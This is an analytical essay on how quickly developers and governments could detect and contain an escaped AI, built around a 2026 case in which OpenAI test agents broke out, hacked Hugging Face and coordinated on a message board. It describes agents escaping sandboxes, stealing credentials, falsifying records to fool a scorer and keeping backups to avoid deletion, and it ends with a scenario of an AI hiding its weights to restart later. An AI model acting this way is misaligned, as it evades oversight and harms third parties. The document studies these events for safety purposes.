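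The alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In between, the agents took full control of a machine underneath their test environment, created an administrator account and read 956 stored secrets. These included login details for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which would be very useful to a system trying to avoid detection.

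OpenAI took another six days to stop all use of the research model. On July 23, staff reported that they had shut down the model's whole family, but they had missed one version, which OpenAI shut down on July 29. OpenAI therefore took ten days to find every running version on its own machines, though by then it had less reason to hurry.

On the longer count, OpenAI took 54 days to notice and six more to finish acting. It owned the machines, so it needed nobody else's consent. This weakens the case for acting alone as a way to be fast, because 90 percent of the 60 days went to noticing, which acting alone does not shorten.

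### Who noticed first?

An OpenAI team was the first to notice a problem. In late May, around when agents first reached the internet, it saw some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. Hugging Face was the first to recognise an attack, but it did not know whose AI was responsible.

The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face early on Saturday, July 11. Their last recorded action came on Monday afternoon, about 58 hours later, after the security team had cut their network access. The agents had gained administrator control over several groups of servers less than 13 hours after they could first run their own commands.

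Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a language model that sorts the company's security alerts. But according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which covers the company's later account, several security tools produced signals during the attack, and nobody prioritized them enough or connected them. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

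The attack may also have been slowing on its own. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that many of the agents' test runs ended early on July 12, for reasons the investigators did not know. Recorded actions fell from 7,677 on July 11 to 3,892 the next day. The 58 hours are therefore not a reliable measure of how quickly Hugging Face could have stopped the agents if they had stayed fully active.

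Hugging Face then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 actions in hours instead of the usual days. But safety filters on the first commercial models it tried blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to switch to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. An organisation without such a model ready would have lost more time.

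OpenAI did not immediately realize that its own agents were responsible, even after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. The day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. It realized its agents were responsible only on July 20, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the attack.

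The July 19 alert came from the agents' attacks on OpenAI's internal systems, not from their attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked those systems, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server.

### Why OpenAI missed the early signs

OpenAI had at least three chances to react before the attack. The team that saw the message board in late May did not start a wider response. On June 27, staff traced suspicious activity to agents using the board and moving through the network, but the people on call advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

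The third chance came on July 4, when the agents used the package server so heavily that it failed. Responders found an administrator-level break-in. They removed the exposed login details, blocked the known flaw and rebuilt the server, and tests resumed on July 7. These were sensible repairs for an ordinary security fault, but the same kind of agents still had the same reasons to look for another way out. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand what communication between the agents meant.

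OpenAI also had a monitoring system that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while it works, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the current version of the system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Most of the delay therefore came from how people passed on and interpreted what they saw. A company can fix these failures faster than it can invent a new detector. But new kinds of behaviour will probably keep confusing people at first, and an escaped superintelligence would presumably behave in ways no security team had seen before.

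### Incidents at other companies

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) describe incidents at Meta and Google. All of these disclosures came after OpenAI's, perhaps because OpenAI's announcement led other companies to check their own tests.

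Some of the people affected waited much longer to find out. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the tip ended up in spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, which the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). In June, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government health statistics portal, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

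The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against users' intentions, breaking out of tests or faking results. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* quotes OpenAI admitting that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

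When a response involves several institutions, this silence adds to the time to notice. A regulator or a foreign government can begin discussing an escape only after somebody tells it or it finds out for itself. If Anthropic or OpenAI had spotted these cases within an hour and then waited two months to report them, the rest of the world would have been no better prepared.

### From a training pause to a law

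OpenAI reacted within weeks. On August 18 it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, the first time it had paused part of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It did so partly because of the Hugging Face attack and partly because it had decided that another unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Anthropic had disclosed the first of its own break-ins less than three weeks earlier, but it did not follow OpenAI in pausing. It argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

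OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, 36 days after it announced its role. Wijk and colleagues, two of them from METR and one from Redwood Research, published their findings the same day, after six days on OpenAI's premises. Hugging Face had published its own technical timeline only two weeks after the attack ended. That week, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

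On September 20, soon after the new safeguards took effect, an internal research model found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

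The whole response took less than three hours. Two months earlier, in July, the same steps had taken OpenAI more than eleven days, about a hundred times as long. Nearly all of the remaining delay came from the part of the response that was supposed to be automatic.

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 until October 1. It later moved this work offline and had its strongest models look for ways out. They found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be separate, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

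In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. That excludes the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to give the order. OpenAI's August plan aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If the alert was severe, staff would then have 30 minutes to show that it was false before they were expected to pause the work. A response under those rules could take about an hour, which would have been fast enough to interrupt the agents at Hugging Face long before they gained administrator control.

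Legislation moved much more slowly. As of December 4, four and a half months after OpenAI's announcement, none of the three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most capable AI had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. American and Chinese leaders had also discussed AI by that date, as a later section describes.

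One of the proposals, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it immediately, they would begin in about June 2028, almost two years after the attack. Lawmakers might move faster during an ongoing emergency, which this was not. But the powers they create would help against an escape only if they were already in force, so the slower pace is the relevant one for preparation.

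### How easy was this case?

The agents were not superintelligent. They duplicated one another's work, got in one another's way and misunderstood the test they were trying to cheat. Many already had the answer but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. A superintelligence would probably waste less effort and leave fewer traces.

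The agents also made little attempt to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the July message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents did study how to falsify records of their own actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts they checked, but the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI found little evidence that agents had tried to deceive human reviewers, and reported that none of the attempts it saw had changed the logs its monitors read.

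Some agents tried to preserve information, though survival was not their goal. In June, OpenAI agents used a German wiki to share ways around their restrictions and to store information in case individual agents were shut down. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that when the wiki's administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". The agent may have done this because it wanted to finish a task, but it still shows that a system can make itself harder to remove without fearing death.

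Finally, OpenAI owned the hardware. It did not have to find hidden copies in other countries, persuade a cloud company to help or ask a government for access. All four differences suggest that people would respond more slowly to an escaped superintelligence. The main difference that suggests a faster response is that the staff who let the test continue on June 27 did not think they were deciding whether to stop a dangerous AI. People who did think so would probably act faster.

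### Fast learning or slow detection?

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", a limited incident that shows a larger danger is real. What followed is good evidence that institutions can learn from such incidents. Within about two months, and without waiting for a law, OpenAI cut its response time from days to hours and Hugging Face changed how quickly its alerts reach people. Outside investigators also got access to more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts, so other developers can learn from what went wrong.

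One reason for pessimism is that OpenAI took weeks to understand what was happening, even though the agents were conspicuous. They communicated on a server inside the company and overloaded it until it failed, and their written reasoning openly discussed cheating. Transformer called the attack a textbook case of misalignment and loss of control, but it falls well short of the stricter definitions of loss of control because OpenAI could still shut the model down.

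Monitoring works less well when an AI is trying to avoid it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports results from Anthropic's tests of monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. Over ten trials, the monitors caught only eight of the 40 specially designed simulated attacks every time. They never caught 20 of the attacks, so quicker alerts would not help with those.

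These two readings are compatible. Developers can learn quickly from behaviour they notice and survive, but we can infer little from that about how they would do against a system whose misbehaviour they could not notice. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If she is right, companies that did not learn from it may not get another incident as mild.

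OpenAI's faster response also works only on its own machines. Its 35-second halt would not stop a copy running on rented computers in another country. Someone would have to find that copy and persuade whoever controlled the computers to switch it off.

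## Could governments agree that an escaped AI is real and dangerous?

In the invented case used earlier, people spent 30 days agreeing on a response. To agree, they would have to accept five separate conclusions, and they could get stuck at any of them:

1. Something is wrong.
2. An AI caused it.
3. No person or state directs that AI.
4. It is dangerous enough to justify great cost.
5. This response is the right one.

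If officials are 90 percent sure of each of the five conclusions, assuming the earlier ones are true, they are only 59 percent sure of all five (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). To be 90 percent sure of all five, they would have to be about 98 percent sure of each. A hostile system could stall a decision by raising strong doubt about just one conclusion.

| Conclusion | Useful evidence | How a hostile system could corrupt it |
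|---|---|---|
| Something is wrong | Security alerts, payment records, reports from victims | Delete logs; make its attacks look like ordinary faults or crimes |
| An AI caused it | Superhuman speed; recovered model files or written reasoning | Work at a human pace; hire people for the visible parts |
| Nobody directs it | The developer's records; cooperation from suspected states | Plant fake orders; attack from a rival state's computers |
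| It is dangerous | Tests on a captured copy; signs that it is spreading | Do badly on the tests; make itself useful |
| The response is right | Exercises, engineering estimates, small trials | Forge expert advice; pay people to campaign against the response |

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, people reached these conclusions at different times. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew whose AI was responsible. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026) reports that the White House was monitoring the incident by July 23, two days after OpenAI announced its role. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment and others called for more transparency. So people were still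 arguing about how serious the attack was after they knew who had caused it.

OpenAI settled the question of responsibility by admitting that it was responsible, but the developer of an escaped superintelligence might not recognise the system as its own, or might fear lawsuits. It is also harder to show that an AI has no sponsor than to show that it has one, because a single genuine order would prove a government's involvement, while no amount of searching could rule out such an order. Matching a captured copy to a developer's model would show where the AI came from but not whether someone was directing it, since spies could have stolen it. Investigators might look for behaviour that no sponsor would want, such as equally damaging attacks on every major power, but a hostile system could spare one country to make it look guilty.

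Governments may not hear that something is wrong. According to Booth, California and New York require large AI companies to disclose a safety incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or damage property worth over $1 billion. OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the July attack. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version legislators originally passed would have required OpenAI to disclose it.

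### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND, an American research organisation, has studied how officials might handle such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of its Robot Insurgency exercise, held over two months from spring 2025. RAND planned each two-hour session for 10 to 16 players, who played the president's senior security advisers and had to recommend what the president should do.

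In the first turn, players learned of a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set one week later, a briefing confirmed that AI agents that nobody controlled had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

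The players' central problem was that the best response to one culprit ruled out the best response to another. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese military action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they might want a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so the response depended on attribution, or establishing who was behind the attack.

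A mistake about the culprit could therefore cause a military standoff as well as delay. If the United States wrongly blamed China and moved its forces, China would probably mobilise too, which US officials would see as confirmation. The two countries best placed to shut down data centres would then be preparing to fight each other. A hostile system would gain a great deal from planting false evidence, even if it held up for only a week.

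Players also looked for measures that would be useful whoever was to blame:

- Strengthen cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military assets, including command and communications.
- Isolate data centres that the attacker may have compromised.
- Prepare plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and driverless vehicles.

A government could start all of these before it had identified the attacker. Isolating data centres would probably help most against an escaped AI, because it could cut the system off from some of its hardware. Neutralising robots may be harder to do than to plan, and players in every run questioned whether the United States could shut down connected machines on a large scale.

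In every run, players also wanted a back channel to Beijing for dealing with a rogue AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. China's one-page statement gave few details. A channel would let the two governments talk sooner, but it would not make a denial believable, because a guilty government would also deny responsibility. China could make its denial more convincing by sharing information that a guilty government would probably withhold, such as records of attacks on its own power stations, or by letting American investigators examine affected computers.

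### What the exercise can't tell us

Players learned who was responsible in the second turn of the exercise. Real officials would have a disputed intelligence assessment, and some of them would not believe it. The exercise is good evidence that attribution matters, but not of how long attribution would take. The story was also fixed in advance, so a mistaken threat against China in the first turn did not change what happened in the second. Every player took the role of an American official, so nobody played China or the AI.

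Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts filled the rest. One group of 12 included nine junior analysts. The organisers chose many of the officials for their work on AI policy, so a real group of presidential advisers might know less about AI. RAND based its findings on observers' notes and slightly changed the scenario between runs. The results are more useful as a list of problems officials would face than as a forecast of what they would do.

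### Seven warning signs

Governments might agree sooner if they had already settled what to look for. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposed a framework for this in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). The framework adapts a method that American intelligence agencies used in the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack. It lists seven behaviours to watch for, called "indicators". A documented case of one is an "indication".

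The table applies the indicators to the attack on Hugging Face, using what investigators and OpenAI later found.

| Indicator | Meaning | Present in the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to comply | Partly: some agents falsified records, but to fool an automatic scorer |
| Manipulation | Exploiting people or coordinating with other AIs to get round controls | Yes: agents coordinated through a message board |
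| Deception | Causing people to believe something false | Little evidence |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | No clear evidence |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access or tools beyond its permitted limits | Yes: agents stole login details and took over servers |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal its makers did not intend | Probably: agents tried to get a high score by cheating |
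| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becoming less aligned during use | Unclear |

The framework also has warning levels from 0, where nobody has seen any of these behaviours, to 5, where control has broken down and harm is widespread. At level 1, the behaviours appear only in research or tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in ordinary use, and level 3 consistent patterns across several uses. The criteria for level 4, "severe", include three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

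Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say what level the world has reached, and the July attack is hard to place. It involved at least two indicators, probably three, and harmed a real company, so it seems to belong at level 4. But in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that the difference between levels 3 and 4 is whether people can still reverse the situation. OpenAI could switch the agents off, which suggests level 3. Someone who wanted to play the attack down could even argue for level 1 because the agents were taking a test, although the company they broke into was not part of the test.

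Counting indicators could also cause false alarms. In one of the framework's examples, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's database in 2025 after being told repeatedly not to change anything, and created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the damage. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the incident as isolated and quickly contained, but they also see signs of deception, self-preservation and scheming in it. Those three indicators, along with the concealment and measurable harm, would put it at level 4 too.

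The framework could also miss the most dangerous systems, because people can record only the behaviour they notice. A superintelligence that hid well could keep the warning level low until it was ready to act. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that AI may get out of control in ways nobody has foreseen, and that such systems may already be in use on a large scale by level 4. The signs still give officials in different countries a common vocabulary, but the officials would have to agree on the criteria before an incident. Otherwise each government could choose the level that suited it.

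### Would a warning shot unite governments?

One view is that officials will agree once they have seen a frightening incident. Smith and colleagues expect American policy on advanced AI to develop mainly in response to crises and specific incidents. Booth reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, called the July attack an "important wake-up call".

There are two arguments against expecting governments to agree. The first is MIRI's prediction that a superintelligence would avoid giving people a reason to act before it was secure. The incidents people do see would then come mostly from weaker or clumsier systems, and might make escaped AIs seem easy to catch. The second is that companies and the public will find harmless explanations for incidents. In the Institute for Security and Technology's interview, Tkeshelashvili said that people often dismiss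 worrying behaviour in AI products as "glitches".

Companies can also get used to such behaviour. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the July attack looked like a big warning shot to people outside the company, but that related incidents had been happening inside it for a while. The day before OpenAI announced its role in the attack, it disclosed that another model had escaped its restricted test environment. In April, Anthropic disclosed that a version of its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access, which the company discovered after the model emailed a researcher.

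Some ordinary explanations are also correct. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that OpenAI had not truly sealed off the test environment, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. This is a good criticism of OpenAI's security, but it also gives people who doubt the wider danger a reason to think that better isolation would solve the problem.

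In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. In October, an AP-NORC poll found that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

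People clearly took the danger at least somewhat seriously, but these results don't show that the July attack had changed their minds. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 53 percent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March, before the attack. Because that question was about daily life, it could have missed a growing fear of rogue AI. In the same poll, 52 percent were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. In a crisis, many people might therefore first suspect that a human was responsible.

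Many people might also not believe AI companies, which would hold much of the best evidence about an escaped system. In the same poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies. The polls did not measure whether people would accept weeks without online banking or cloud services, a much bigger sacrifice than slower AI development.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies and governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities and warned that people could lose control of AI. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said they shared his concerns. The next day, President Trump called such warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces", according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose the race to China if Congress rushed to regulate AI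 in an emergency session.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, told AI companies to go ahead and slow down if their unreleased models were scary enough. But he said their motives were not purely altruistic, because they could face huge lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He also wrote, "I don't see what you see in the lab." This is a practical obstacle to agreement, because officials who can't examine the evidence themselves have to judge how far to trust the people reporting it, who nearly always have something to gain or lose.

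Less than two weeks after Trump's remarks, his government agreed to the incident channel with China. At the summit, Chinese President Xi Jinping said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Governments can evidently take small precautions together without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, but shutting down data centres would be much harder without such agreement.

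Events since July fit the pessimists' prediction about explanations better than the hope that a visible incident would unite governments. But the attack killed nobody, and officials might react differently to one that did. These events also can't be used to test the prediction that capable systems would avoid causing incidents, because nobody can count the incidents they avoided.

### False alarms and missed alarms

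Leaders can make two opposite mistakes. They can respond to a threat that isn't there, or fail to respond to one that is. In a simple calculation, a response is worthwhile if

**chance that the threat is real > cost of the response ÷ harm it would prevent if the threat is real**

Suppose isolating one data centre costs $100 million and would prevent $100 billion of harm if a rogue AI were inside. Isolating it would be worthwhile if the chance of a rogue AI being there were above 0.1 percent. If a national shutdown cost $1 trillion and would prevent $10 trillion of harm from a rogue AI, the chance that the AI was real would have to be above 10 percent. A more expensive response needs stronger evidence unless it prevents proportionately more harm.

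If the possible harm is human extinction, weighing the risks could justify a shutdown even on very weak evidence. Leaders are unlikely to accept that, because the damage from a shutdown would be immediate and certain, and voters would blame them for it. They would probably want to be fairly sure of the danger first, which would take time.

Suppose officials start out 1 percent sure that a rogue AI is responsible, and every three days new evidence doubles the odds, meaning the chance that one is responsible divided by the chance that one isn't. As in the earlier invented case, people take 60 days to notice the escape and 14 days to carry out the response.

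| How sure leaders want to be | Days spent gathering evidence | Day the response takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 84 |
| 50% | 20 | 94 |
| 90% | 29 | 103 |
| 99% | 40 | 114 |

If the contestable period is 100 days, leaders who act when they are 50 percent sure finish in time, and those who wait until they are 90 percent sure finish three days late. But leaders who always act when they are 10 percent sure would be wrong about nine times out of ten. After one or two unnecessary shutdowns, few people would support another. A hostile system could exploit this by staging scares that turn out to have ordinary causes. It could also make good evidence harder to find. If this made the odds double every six days instead of every three, leaders would need 59 days to become 90 percent sure.

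A coalition that needs unanimous consent has to wait for its most sceptical member. If four governments each required a different level of certainty listed in the table, they would spend 40 days gathering evidence, although one of them would have been ready after 10. That government could act 30 days sooner on its own, partly because it accepts weaker evidence, which also makes it the most likely to act on a false alarm.

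Leaders might not always wait for proof. In RAND's exercise, players who were unsure whether more attacks were coming favoured more aggressive responses, even disruptive ones. Fear of another attack makes waiting seem riskier. But players felt this pressure before they knew who was responsible, when an aggressive response could easily have hit the wrong target.

Governments could reduce the problem by matching each measure to the strength of their evidence. They could isolate one suspicious data centre while they were still very unsure, and save a national shutdown for when they were more confident. They could set these thresholds in advance so that officials would not have to negotiate them during a crisis. But small measures might alert the AI. If it moved its copies elsewhere after losing one data centre, governments would gain some evidence but lose the surprise that a larger shutdown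 might need.

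## What could an emergency shutdown achieve?

Even if governments agreed in time that an escaped superintelligence was real and dangerous, they would still need an action strong enough to stop it. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) of RAND looks for one among three methods that might reach the whole world and that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice: nuclear explosions in space that destroy electronics, a shutdown of the internet, and AI tools that would fight the rogue AI (covered in the next section).

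He doubts that any of them would work reliably, but he assumes an AI that can already survive without human maintainers. A system that still needed people would be more vulnerable, because it could not get a wrecked data centre running again without technicians.

### Nuclear pulses

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse. Its gamma rays knock electrons out of the air, and these electrons give off a burst of radio energy as they curve through the Earth's magnetic field. Wires on the ground pick up the burst like antennas. The first part of the pulse is the most dangerous to small electronics. It can reach about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to produce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, and longer wires pick up more. A slower part of the pulse can damage the power grid.

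Buildings weaken the pulse. One with metal siding and no windows would cut its strength about tenfold, so the same antenna would pick up only about 50 volts. Many modern devices also have some protection against static shocks. Vermeer thinks large computing facilities, which would probably be the main targets, may be especially well shielded. The only way to find out how much damage a pulse would do is to set one off.

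One explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area would get less than half the peak strength. Only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland, would get more than three-quarters of it. A bigger bomb hardly helps, because the peak levels off, and a higher explosion covers more ground with a weaker pulse. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at more than three-quarters of peak strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. For a tenth of the world's land, the sum is:

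**10% × 150 million km² ÷ 100,000 km² per explosion = 150 explosions**

The explosions would have to be spaced out because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover after each one. A system with copies in several countries could use those gaps to react.

Vermeer lists four assumptions that must all hold for such an attack to make sense:

1. The pulse damages or disrupts enough of the electronics that the AI uses.
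2. The United States has enough suitable weapons, and the means to deliver them.
3. The attack harms the AI more than it harms people's ability to survive and keep fighting.
4. Other nuclear states do not respond with their own weapons.

The second assumption is the easiest to meet if the targets are few, such as all the data centres in one country. The third is much harder. Damage to the grid might help, because a long blackout would eventually stop data centres that ran out of diesel. But people would also lose the electricity, telephones and computers they needed to find whatever had survived. If the AI had backups in shielded places, it could return when people were much less able to fight it.

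The fourth assumption means that the United States could launch the attack alone, but could not do so safely without talking to other countries first. The attack would use nuclear weapons to cripple those countries' infrastructure. Unless they had received a warning they believed, it would look like the start of a nuclear war. Convincing them that a rogue AI was to blame could take weeks.

Barnett and colleagues suggest research into pulse weapons for the case where an AI has spread to personal computers. Homes usually provide less shielding than a windowless metal building, so a pulse might do more damage to computers in homes. But personal computers are spread over far more land than data centres, so the attack would need many more explosions.

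### Three ways to shut down the internet

The purpose of an internet shutdown would be to stop the system from spreading and its copies from working together. Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet, which governments could combine.

One way to shut down the internet is to disrupt routing, the process that directs data from one network to another. The internet consists of about 200,000 separately run networks. Each announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and they pass the information on. A small group of very large networks, called Tier 1 providers, connects the rest. If they all withdrew their announcements at about the same time, most of the internet would become unreachable. They could prolong the outage by ignoring other networks' withdrawals, as happened by accident during a major failure in 2020.

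The United States would have to control nearly all the Tier 1 providers. No official list of them exists, but most are probably based abroad. Monitoring systems would detect such a large disturbance and might automatically reverse it. Five regional registries issue the certificates that networks can use to check one another's announcements, so someone who controlled the registries might be able to make many routes look invalid. Only networks that check the certificates strictly would be affected. In a 2022 survey of network operators interested in routing security, only 15 percent had reviewed or tested early versions of the stricter system.

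The second way targets the domain name system, which turns a website's name into the numerical address that computers use. Only 12 organisations operate the system's 13 top-level "root" servers and their nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine are based in the United States and the others in friendly countries (Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan), which makes this the most practical of the three ways for Washington. But many other computers keep copies of the root servers' information, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. After that, people would have trouble finding websites, but an AI that had saved the numerical addresses could still use them.

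The third way is to physically disconnect exchange points, the buildings where networks connect to each other, and the undersea cables that carry more than 99 percent of internet traffic between continents. There are more than 1,000 active exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables. Vermeer thinks it would be impossible to disconnect them all in time. It would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and private links and satellites would still carry some traffic.

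Shutting just the 10 to 20 largest internet exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic, because it is so concentrated. By one estimate, 50 to 70 percent of all internet traffic in 2016 passed through data centres in a single county in Virginia.

A partial shutdown would do much more to stop an escaped system from spreading than to stop its copies from coordinating. If the shutdown slowed one of the system's connections from one gigabit per second to a hundredth of that, sending a copy of the 2.5-terabyte *AI 2027* model would take 23 days instead of five and a half hours. But a short written instruction to an existing copy would still arrive in well under a second.

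Even a complete internet shutdown would leave every copy of the system running on its own chips. A copy in a single data centre could go on planning, improving its software or directing any equipment in the building, though it could no longer hire people online or move its money. The people searching for it would also have to coordinate without the internet. The shutdown would therefore help more against a system that depended heavily on rented computers and hired workers than against one that had already gathered what it needed in a few places.

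### From one building to the power grid

Both of these methods start with drastic measures. Gruetzemacher instead proposes starting with small measures and moving to more harmful ones as the danger grows.

| Class | What people restrict or shut down | Likely damage | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Suspicious programs, or at most one facility | Mostly local outages | The developer or the facility's operator |
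| 1 | Groups of data centres, parts of the network, robots | Severe economic harm; failing supply chains if it lasts for days | Governments, usually several together |
| 2 | Power and production over wide areas | Loss of food, water and medical care, probably for billions of people | The highest political leaders |

Developers have made the most progress with Class 0. OpenAI's system for halting a research job within 35 seconds of a decision covers all the models running on its research computers. If the system itself fails, the models' output stops too, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. Gruetzemacher recommends that emergency switches in general work this way, since a hostile AI could otherwise keep running by disabling the switch.

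Businesses that use AI agents can buy something similar. Axios describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that blocks an agent's login details, for a single request or for a whole company's account. This should work on an agent that has only the access the business gave it, but it would not stop a system that had opened its own accounts elsewhere or stolen other people's passwords.

The step from Class 0 to Class 1 would probably be abrupt. Gruetzemacher thinks an AI that had spread beyond one data centre would rarely be in just two or three, so closing a few more buildings would not be enough. Governments might have to shut down whole cloud regions without knowing which machines the system was using. If it had moved to home computers, even those shutdowns might not reach it.

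Class 2 would cut off the electricity that every copy needs, but leaders would be slowest to take this step. Gruetzemacher wants them to be extremely confident in the threat first, and concedes that they may not reach that confidence quickly. In the earlier hypothetical, officials needed 40 days to become 99 percent sure, and a system that only a power cut could stop might use those days to make itself independent of the grid.

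He also suggests that the people at the controls may need standing orders to cut the power if they lose contact with their leaders. This would prevent the system from avoiding shutdown by jamming communications. But it would also let the system, or a terrorist, black out a country by cutting its telephone lines.

Gruetzemacher takes the idea of an escalation ladder from nuclear strategy, where escalating one step at a time gives an opponent a chance to back down. A superintelligence could use the time between steps to prepare for the next one, so the ladder suits weaker systems and cases where officials don't yet know what they are facing. Once they know that a superintelligence has spread to many sites, they may do better to skip steps.

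### Why containment is not enough

Containment stops the system from spreading and acting freely, but people cannot leave the power or the internet off for long. If they restore services while a usable copy still exists, the danger returns, which Gruetzemacher says "essentially resets the clock". He therefore adds a second stage, neutralization, in which people remove the system before lifting the restrictions.

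A shutdown might not even return the world to the situation it was in before. In his example, the AI splits its weights into pieces and hides them on many people's home devices, along with a small program that reads the news. When the news suggests that governments are relaxing the restrictions, the program reassembles the pieces and restarts the AI, with a message the AI has written to itself. The AI would run slowly at first, but it would know how people had beaten it the last time.

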